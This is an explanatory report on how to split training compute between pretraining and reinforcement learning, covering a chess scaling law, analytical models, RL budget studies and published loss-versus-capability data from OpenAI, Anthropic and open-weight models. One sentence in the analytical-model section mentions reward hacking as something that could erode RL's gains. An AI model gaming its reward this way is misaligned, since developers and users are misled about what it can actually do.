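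Most of these runs ended well before the model approached its ceiling. On that part of the S-curve, success rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted a line to each run, then looked for features of the base model that predicted its height and slope. Their law is

R = f(L) + g × (log C_RL − log C_ref),

with logarithms to base 10. R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium to high difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10^20 FLOPs. The first term, f(L), is the success rate the model would have after 10^20 FLOPs of RL. The second term adjusts for the RL it actually received, with g as the gain from each tenfold increase.

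Pretraining affects both terms. Models with lower loss had higher success rates after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at the reference level. The slope, g, increased with the number of pretraining tokens and, to a lesser extent, with model size. A model pretrained for longer therefore started RL from a better position and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its result from the others. The predictions used only the model's size and number of pretraining tokens, and their typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When the researchers left out every run of the largest model, the typical error for those runs rose to 4.8 points. Predictions for models above 680 million parameters could easily be further off.

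They also checked the pattern on their 1-billion-parameter language model, the one that improved faster under RL after longer pretraining on mathematics. They gave the same SFT and RL to 14 versions saved at different points in pretraining. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher success rate after RL, and the slope rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. This supports the form of the law, but they tested only one model size and did not search over ways to split compute, so the results don't show what share RL should get in a language model.

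### The best RL share in chess

The law can estimate the results of training plans that nobody has run, so Shen and colleagues used it to compare about 400 splits for each combination of total budget (10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs) and model size (20 million to 2 billion parameters). For each size, they recorded the best split at the smallest budget where that size was the best choice. RL's share was about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the usual recommendation for the same pretraining compute, so planning for RL did not require an unusually small or large model.

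The measured runs showed the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. At small budgets, the extra RL gained by starting it earlier did not make up for the weaker base model. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less, and additional compute was better used for RL.

These shares apply to pass@1. RL raised pass@16 for the smallest model, quickly at first and then more slowly, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. The case for a large RL share is therefore weaker when users can generate many attempts and check them automatically.

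### How RL changed the choice of moves

Chess also lets researchers measure how likely a model is to choose each legal move in a position. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model by averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning, and compared the probabilities before RL with those at several points during it. They sorted the changes into types, of which the main three were these:

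| Type of change | Correct move before RL | Effect of RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification | Among the model's top three moves | Its probability rises |
| Discovery | Outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | It enters the top three |
| Reinforced error | Outside the top three | It stays outside, while the model's favourite wrong move becomes more likely |

On easy puzzles, amplification was by far the most common of the three. On harder puzzles, discoveries and reinforced errors both became more common. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a single wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability across many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial probability.

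This helps explain the pass@16 results. Discoveries can make some puzzles solvable within 16 attempts, but reinforced errors can make others unsolvable, so the gains and losses partly cancel in the average. Amplification on easy puzzles mostly raises pass@1.

The experiment also tested whether RL simply exaggerates the model's existing preferences. If it did, raising every move's earlier probability to the same power, then rescaling so that they sum to 1, would reproduce the probabilities after RL. After 750 steps, the best single power accounted for only 17% of the change. Even when Shen and colleagues fitted a separate power to each position, the median share accounted for was 49%. RL evidently changed the probabilities in different ways in different positions, which is evidence against the simplest version of the amplification view. It is weaker evidence for new abilities, because a move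 counts as a discovery even if the model had a 4% chance of playing it before RL.

RL improved the search for good moves more than it improved long-range planning. The models considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better ones, but did not look further ahead. They rarely found the full solution when it required several correct moves in a row.

### Why RL's share rises with the budget

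A simplified version of the law shows why RL should get a larger share as budgets grow. This calculation is an illustration, not a result from the chess paper. Suppose the part of the pretraining loss that training can remove equals a·C_pre^(−b), where C_pre is pretraining compute and a and b are constants. Suppose also that each unit of loss lowers the final success rate by a fixed amount s, and that g is constant.

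One more unit of pretraining compute then adds s·a·b·C_pre^(−b−1) to the success rate, and one more unit of RL compute adds g/(ln 10·C_RL). Setting these gains equal gives

C_RL / C_pre = g·C_pre^b / (ln 10·s·a·b).

Returns diminish in both stages, but slightly faster in pretraining. A tenfold increase in compute reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of ten in RL and by a factor of 10^(1+b), a little more than ten, in pretraining. RL compute therefore has to grow slightly faster than pretraining compute to keep the gain from the next unit equal in both stages.

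Standard estimates for language models imply that b is about 0.15. At an RL share of 20%, RL gets a quarter as much compute as pretraining, a ratio of 0.25. With ten times as much pretraining compute, the best ratio rises by a factor of 10^0.15, or 1.41, to 0.35, and RL's share becomes 26%. Another tenfold increase raises the share to 33%, and it reaches 50% after a total increase of about 10,000 times.

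RL's share rises more slowly under the full chess law than under this formula. In chess, b is about 0.25, and moving from the best budget for 50 million parameters to the best budget for 680 million takes roughly 60 times the compute. Over that range, the formula would raise RL's share from 20% to about 40%, but the full law raises it only to 28%. One likely reason is that f is curved in the full law, so each reduction in loss adds more to the success rate than the previous one, which makes further pretraining more valuable.

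The success rate is not very sensitive to the exact RL share. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, and the best RL share is 20%. In the simplified model, cutting that share to 10% lowers the success rate by about half a percentage point, and doubling it to 40% lowers it by about one point. Shen and colleagues also found that a range of splits gave nearly the same predicted result, although the whole range moved upwards as compute grew.

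It also matters whether the budget is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. For Olmo 3, RL took about 20 times as many GPU-hours per estimated FLOP as pretraining did. Because returns to RL are logarithmic in the simplified model, needing more GPU-hours per FLOP does not change the share of the budget RL should get. It only reduces the number of FLOPs that share provides. A developer with limited GPU-hours who follows the 20% rule should therefore spend 20% of them on RL, which at Olmo 3's ratio would be only about 1% of the FLOPs. So a very small RL share in FLOPs can be close to the best split of money or machine time.

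### Why the trend cannot simply continue

The chess law cannot hold at the budgets of leading developers, because it eventually predicts success rates above 100%. The fitted numbers limit f(L) to about 68%, however low the pretraining loss goes, but the RL term has no limit. At 5 points for each tenfold increase, the prediction would pass 100% at about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOPs of RL, roughly 240 times the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. It would pass 100% even sooner if g kept rising with the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues describe the straight line as a local approximation and warn against applying it far outside the range they measured.

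In reality, returns to RL shrink as a model approaches its ceiling, and this can reverse the trend. As a second illustration, suppose RL follows the S-curve and the model is already well past C_mid. The remaining gap to the ceiling then shrinks in proportion to 1/C_RL^B. If more pretraining raises the ceiling but leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, the best amount of RL compute grows as

C_RL ∝ C_pre^((1+b)/(1+B)).

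With b = 0.15 and B = 2, the exponent is about 0.38. If pretraining compute grows by a factor of 10, RL compute should grow by a factor of only 2.4, which reduces RL's share of the total from 20% to about 6%.

There is some evidence that pretraining raises the ceiling. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% depending on how long pretraining had lasted, and it was higher when pretraining loss was lower. No other model was trained for long enough to estimate its ceiling.

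Whether RL's share should rise or fall therefore depends heavily on how much the model can still learn from its RL tasks. More RL on a fixed set of problems eventually stops improving the model. Adding harder problems can extend the gains, but only if the model sometimes solves them. The cost of writing new tasks and checkers, which none of these formulas includes, may then limit RL before compute does.

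### A model in which RL's share rises and then falls

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* finds this rise and fall in a much simpler mathematical setting. During pretraining, a small network learns which features of its input carry useful information. These features then stay fixed, and a second network learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions from them, usually six. During SFT, the second network gets a label for each decision, but some labels are wrong. During RL, it gets a reward only if every decision is right, so early rewards are rare for the same reason as in the earlier P^T calculation.

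Pretraining received most of the compute in the best plans. When 20% of SFT labels were wrong, RL's share rose and then fell as the total budget grew. A plan with all three stages beat plans that left out either SFT or RL. Of those two shorter plans, pretraining plus SFT did better at small budgets, and pretraining plus RL did better at large ones.

This result differs from the chess result partly because SFT competes with RL for compute here, whereas Shen and colleagues used the same SFT recipe throughout. SFT helps the model through the early period of RL, when it rarely earns a reward. In this setting, a longer SFT stage also lowers the error the model eventually reaches after RL. With pretraining held fixed, the best split therefore moved towards SFT as the budget for the later stages grew.

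Saturation probably contributes as well. Because the pretrained features stay fixed, they set a minimum error that no amount of SFT or RL can remove. That minimum falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving it takes four times as much data. Once SFT and RL bring the error close to the minimum, only more pretraining can reduce it much further. The chess law leaves out saturation because it describes only the part of the curve where RL is still improving steadily.

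SFT is the better use of compute when all its labels are correct, and RL's best share grows as more labels are wrong. In a version of the model with simpler training rules, 20% wrong labels would leave SFT with an error of about 30% on each decision, however good the pretraining. RL avoids this problem only because the model assumes that rewards are always correct. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers would reduce RL's advantage, and reward hacking could reduce it further.

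The percentages depend on how much of the budget each kind of training is assumed to use. The calculation counts 1,000 passes over the pretraining data, and a different number would change pretraining's share. It also counts an RL episode the same as an SFT episode, although a language model has to generate its rollouts before it can learn from them. The budget excludes the cost of labels and checkers. The qualitative pattern is more credible than the numbers, and it is compatible with the chess result if the chess models were still on the rising part of the curve.

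### Dividing compute within RL

An RL budget can go to a larger model or to more training of a smaller one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. For each size, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. The line was steeper for larger models, but the slope grew as

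k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N),

where N is the number of parameters. K_max is the steepest possible slope, and a model with N_0 parameters has half of it. The improvement became small beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model even did better than the 72-billion-parameter one for the same RL compute, because each step took less compute and it could complete more of them.

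This comparison favours large models because it leaves out the compute used to pretrain them. It suits a developer choosing among existing models, but not one who must also train the base model. The formula also sets no ceiling below 100%, so the runs by Khatri and colleagues give reason to distrust it for much longer training.

Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training fixed, RL could reuse a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without significantly changing the final result. Repeating the set 100 times led to overfitting. A shortage of problems may therefore be less urgent than it seems, provided the model has not already learned to solve them all.

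Once the model is fixed, the total number of rollouts is the number of problems per batch times the rollouts per problem times the number of updates. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied all three on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per problem increased with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the best number rose to 512 at the largest budgets, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further gain. The number of problems per batch mattered much less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

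On problems that the base model solved in at most one of 16 attempts, the best number of rollouts levelled off sooner than on the easier set. A very large group of rollouts uses a lot of compute on problems that the model still never solves, and a smaller group leaves compute for more updates on the problems where it is making progress. On the easier set, extra rollouts mainly increased the number of problems that the model solved in all four test attempts, while on the harder set they mainly increased the number that it solved at least once.

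Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of large groups to interference between problems, in which an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Larger groups led to more even progress across problems. Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from changing the number of rollouts per problem while keeping the total batch the same, but they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts, a range too narrow to rule out the larger effect.

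Scoring can take a large part of the budget too. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, a 3-billion-parameter model scored by simple rules earned its highest rewards when about 72% of compute went to weight updates. The best share fell to about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps, mostly because scoring used some of the compute. The best split also depended on the test, since more updates usually improved final answers, but a separate judge rated reasoning quality highest at an intermediate amount. The best runs for each type of reward differed by less than two points in final-answer accuracy, on only 500 problems, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one type over another.

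### Dividing a labelling budget

For some developers, data is scarcer than compute. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of labelled examples between SFT and a later stage. The experiments used up to 15,000 examples for each of four tasks (mathematics, following instructions, summarising and giving helpful answers) and models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most experiments, the later stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without generating new attempts. The paper also tests GRPO.

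They measured the range of splits that achieved at least 90% of the best score. For most tasks, these splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. The acceptable range was usually wider for larger models, and splits that worked on a small model usually worked on a larger one from the same family. Results with GRPO followed the same general pattern but were noisier.

A developer can therefore test five splits on a small model, keep those within 5% or 10% of the best score, and use the middle of that range for the large model. In checks on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this met the 5% target in 94% of cases and the 10% target in 97%. When SFT examples cost up to ten times as much as preference pairs, the range of acceptable splits generally became even wider.

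A 10% tolerance is generous, however. If the best split gives 80% accuracy, 72% still counts as acceptable, and few developers would ignore an eight-point gap. The tolerance also helps explain why the range widens with model size, since 10% of a higher score is more points. With a 5% tolerance, the procedure still helps avoid a bad split, but it will not reliably find the best one.

Wang and colleagues leave training compute out of the budget because, in their experiments, it cost at most $0.0003 per example, against $0.50 to $1 for a human label. Omitting it is reasonable for small models trained on a few thousand examples, but would be badly wrong for large-scale RL if Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task is right. At that price, the number of tasks a developer can afford depends more on the cost of rollouts than on the cost of labels.

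## What have leading developers done, and what did it yield?

The studies of how to divide a budget used small models or started with a finished base model. Leading developers divide far larger budgets and publish little about how. They have released a few ratios for RL and almost no totals. In late 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of many of their models. Comparing those losses with the models' scores gives a rough idea of how much capability came from pretraining and how much from everything after it.

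### Disclosed spending on RL

| Model | What the developer disclosed | What the figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1, against 2.66 million to pretrain their base model | Failed runs and earlier research |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | About ten times more RL compute than before | The starting amount |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs | Any total, and the unit of comparison |
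| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Post-training that cost over 10% as much as pretraining | The split between RL and other post-training |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | More compute after pretraining than in it, with 20 times the RL of Composer 1 | How much compute the base model took |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 FLOPs per training run | Any split between stages |

DeepSeek published its figures in technical papers. The figures for o3, Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 come from announcements by OpenAI, xAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave the Claude figure on social media, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

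DeepSeek-R1's training took about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining its base model, somewhat less than the 9.1% for Olmo 3. By the end of the year, DeepSeek's ratio was above 10%, so it had nearly doubled if both figures were calculated the same way.

xAI's statement is much vaguer. If it means that RL took as many GPU-hours as pretraining, RL could still have taken only about 5% as many FLOPs, going by Olmo 3's ratio.

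By Cursor's figure, post-training took more than half of the total, the highest share in the table, but that share depends on how much compute the base model took as well as on how much Cursor used. An RL run of 10^24 FLOPs is half of the total if the base model also took 10^24 FLOPs, and about 1% if it took 10^26. A company that builds on someone else's base model can reach a very high RL share without giving up any pretraining of its own, so Cursor's share is weak evidence of how a developer that does both stages should divide its resources.

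The Claude figure is an upper limit, roughly 95 times the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. The FLOPs in one training run may therefore be a small part of the compute used to develop a model.

These disclosures suggest that developers moved towards RL during 2025. OpenAI's choices fit that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model. But none of the figures in the table measures what developers gained from the extra RL.

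### Nearly equal losses and very different scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text, which is close to the view that pretraining sets the limits and RL amplifies. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by releasing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both were discussing whether developers should agree to limit pretraining loss, but their data also bear on how to divide compute between pretraining and RL.

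Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, as Kaplan points out, because developers measure it on the base model. Two models with the same loss therefore had about equally good pretraining, at least by this measure, and any difference in their abilities must have another cause. Kaplan measured ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

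| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40% (e^−0.904), compared with about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with large-scale RL to work through a problem before answering, whereas GPT-4o answers directly. o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a much larger base model without that training, had a lower loss but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against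 a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively, though all three had a loss of 0.279. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's abilities follow directly from its pretraining. It is weaker evidence for spending more on RL, partly because one of the four combinations is missing:

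| | Without reasoning RL | With reasoning RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of about 0.88 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | Unknown |

If the gains from pretraining and RL simply added up, a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's RL would score 159. In the chess experiments, better pretraining increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. If language models behave the same way, the score would be higher than 159, and part of the apparent return to RL would come from having a good base model. A score below 159 would suggest that the two stages partly teach the same things.

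OpenAI also has not published how much compute went into GPT-4.5's pretraining or o3's RL, so the losses can't be compared relative to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the OpenAI data but asks for the same chart with training FLOPs in place of dates. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as all of o3's training, RL used compute far more efficiently. If both took the same amount, RL still did better, but by a factor of about two on this index.

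The step from o1 to o3 comes closest to showing how much improvement additional RL compute yields. OpenAI reported using about ten times more RL compute for o3, and the score rose by 6.5 points. This resembles the steady gain per tenfold increase in the chess law, but a single step cannot establish a trend, and o3 also reasoned for longer when answering.

### Pretraining improves again in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between 2023 and the end of 2025. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and GPT-4o only slightly lower. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On this reading, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from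 post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

The loss then started to fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI had listed. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten. The fit leaves out a model with an even lower loss, 0.732, that OpenAI uses internally.

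Capability scores did not accelerate to match. METR found no break at that point in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. The scores in Kaplan's chart did not accelerate either. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year, with no real change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 points a year, although pretraining was improving much more in that period and the loss fell by 0.141.

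The same drop in loss doesn't always come with the same gain in capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by 10 points. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, nearly twice the actual rise, even before counting any improvement in RL.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in the quality of the base model, which loss measures, and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to check their work or try another approach. Benchmarks that don't limit output length reward both. If OpenAI mainly improved the use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly improved the base model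 in 2026, the overall score could keep rising at a similar pace while the loss changed abruptly.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports. It fits the results on habits of reasoning, where a model that could check its work and backtrack improved far more from RL than one that could not. It would also mean that pretraining and RL have alternated as the main source of gains. A simple capability index may not show this, because it measures total capability and not which stage produced the gain.

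The index may also miss some of what pretraining yielded in 2026. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics. Solving a problem that no model had solved before doesn't raise scores on existing benchmarks. But those results also depended on RL and a great deal of computation at run time, so we can't tell from them how much the base model contributed.

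### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems and released two years of accumulated research at once in a model codenamed Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI had plenty of compute waiting by then, so several larger runs could follow quickly. This is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's return to pretraining than the previous section's mathematical model, in which RL's share rises with the budget and then falls because only more pretraining can push the error lower.

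On that account, the later fall was partly catching up, and the flat period did not reflect a decision to spend the money on RL instead. gw offers this as the explanation that others should have to beat, not as definitely true. Anthropic's loss kept falling over roughly the same years, which gives the account some support. METR also attributes part of the difference between the companies to OpenAI's unusually flat start.

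| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
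| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses are from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's chart. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year, more than twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to Anthropic's best internal model. But the second rate compares a released model with an unreleased one, and internal models are always some months ahead. Among released models alone, the loss fell less, from 0.250 to 0.237. METR also judged Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's.

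The 2026 models again show that loss and capability don't always improve together. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse. Still, the model with the lowest loss also has the highest score, and across the whole table lower loss generally goes with higher scores.

Anthropic may also have had its jump from RL later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best index score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and RL began to spread. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observed in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's own rate of progress doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic sped up then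 simply because it had begun large-scale RL. Others credit AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research.

If nostalgebraist is right, scaling up RL gave each company only one lasting increase in its rate of progress. The loss data don't confirm this, since Anthropic's loss also fell by 0.029 between February 2025 and April 2026. Better pretraining, RL and coding agents could all have contributed to that increase, and the public scores are too sparse to separate their effects.

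### How far can the loss figures be trusted?

OpenAI measured every model on code from its own codebase because this code is not on the internet and so is unlikely to be in the models' training data. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, a speaker calls the codebase the company's best held-out test. But it is only one kind of text, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The small size is less of a problem for comparing models, because they all predict the same tokens and much of the random error cancels out, but any bias towards OpenAI's way of writing code would remain.

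Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. He also points out that recent models train on more code, which could make them better at predicting code without making them more capable in general. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve but considers it possible.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the early part of the series. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text contains. If a model's errors on a file add up to 270, the loss is 0.90 when the tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and 1.00 when it cuts the file into 270 longer ones. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary than the one used in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larger vocabularies usually mean fewer tokens, so GPT-4o may have improved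 on GPT-4 by more than the chart suggests. The decline before 2026 would then be steeper and the later acceleration smaller.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is safer because all three very probably use the same tokenizer. OpenAI states that GPT-4o shares its tokenizer with o4-mini, a later reasoning model.

Loss also has a floor, because nobody could predict every token of a program with certainty, but its value is unknown. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 would have removed 16% of the error that training can remove if the floor were zero, and 47% if it were 0.6. A modest-looking drop in loss could therefore be a large improvement, and there is no particular reason to treat a straight line through the losses as the right trend.

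Finally, developers can change the loss without changing the finished model much. 机器之心 lists Kaplan's examples, including how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and a mismatch between the test's format and the training data's. Differences of 0.002, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3, are probably too small to mean anything. The two companies' numbers are not comparable because each company uses its own data. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes can be compared.

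### Open-weight models as a check

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by measuring the loss of models whose weights are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. A linear formula then predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date.

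The formula accounted for 90% of the variation. At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. About 52% of the progress therefore came from something that pretraining loss does not capture.

Ivanov ran the analysis on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, and the result hardly changed. That weakens Ord's objection about code, but only for open models. OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more sharply than the open models' data did.

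The 52% reflects more than RL, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time at a given loss, including SFT data and the ability to use long answers. Open-weight developers may also have trained on the outputs of stronger models, in which case some of the gain comes from another company's RL. Because all 19 were reasoning models, the estimate leaves out the initial jump that separated o1 from GPT-4o. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

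### What else changed between GPT-4o and o3?

Thinking time is the most obvious explanation for part of the 22-point gain. GPT-4o writes its answer straight away, while o1 and o3 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. RL taught them to use those tokens well, so the gain depends on both the training and the extra compute at run time. A developer pays for RL once, but pays for long answers every time somebody uses the model. Counting the whole gain as a return on training would therefore lead a developer to overvalue RL when dividing a training budget.

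A fairer comparison would hold the length of the answers fixed. There is some evidence that pretraining would look better in such a test. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects results in which a base model's loss correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. Lower loss seems to help a model do more in its head, and RL to help it do more on paper. An index that lets each model answer in its usual way, as Anthropic's does, gives more weight to the second. (Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public can use them, another reason to compare models only within a company.)

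OpenAI's reasoning models also had better data. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes their training as a mixture of RL on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality examples. OpenAI has not published how much each contributed. In the open experiments described earlier, SFT on worked solutions sometimes contributed more to final accuracy than the RL that followed, so a large part of o1's gain could have come from the examples.

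The three models may not all share a base. OpenAI keeps secret how its models are related, and AI Futures Project offers only a best guess. GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base, since their losses are equal. But a lab could also have trained a base model further on worked solutions before RL without much effect on its loss on company code.

### When RL's output becomes pretraining data

Comparing the two stages becomes harder still if the output of RL is used in pretraining. A model trained with RL can solve problems that its base model rarely solved, and a developer can add the attempts that pass a checker to the next base model's training data. The next model then begins RL with a higher success rate, although its developer spent nothing extra on its RL.

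Several published examples use training data generated by other models. The mid-training data in the Llama experiments included long solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and NVIDIA's coding recipe included records of agents at work. The Qwen3 Technical Report (2025) describes using earlier Qwen models, including some specialised in mathematics and code, to write trillions of tokens for pretraining itself. The finished version of the earlier mathematics model had been through RL, but the report does not specify which versions wrote the data.

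Reuse can also happen by accident. DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that its base model's web data included answers written by OpenAI's models. Those pages predated the first public reasoning models, so they can't have contained o1's solutions. Web text from later years presumably contains a lot of reasoning that RL helped to produce, and any base model trained on it gets some of the benefit.

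There is less evidence about the leading American developers. Anthropic lists synthetic data among the things that still need huge amounts of compute, but doesn't say how much of that data comes from models trained with RL, or which training stage uses it. At least some very likely comes from such models, given how well training on their output works for open models. How much of the 2026 fall in loss this explains is unknown.

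Reusing model outputs as training data can make either pretraining or RL look more effective than it was. If agents trained with RL write good code and the next base model learns from it, that model will probably predict code better. Its lower loss then looks like a result of pretraining alone, although part of it came from RL. A few billion tokens of worked solutions may also greatly change how a model responds to RL while barely changing its average loss, so the resulting gain looks like a result of RL even though it came from the data.

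Using models to generate training data makes compute budgets hard to interpret. Olmo 3's developers used more than four times as many GPU-hours to generate synthetic data for post-training as to pretrain their largest model, though the chips may not be comparable. Neither the pretraining nor the RL figure includes those hours. A developer could report a small RL share while using a lot of compute on RL for the models that generate its training data.

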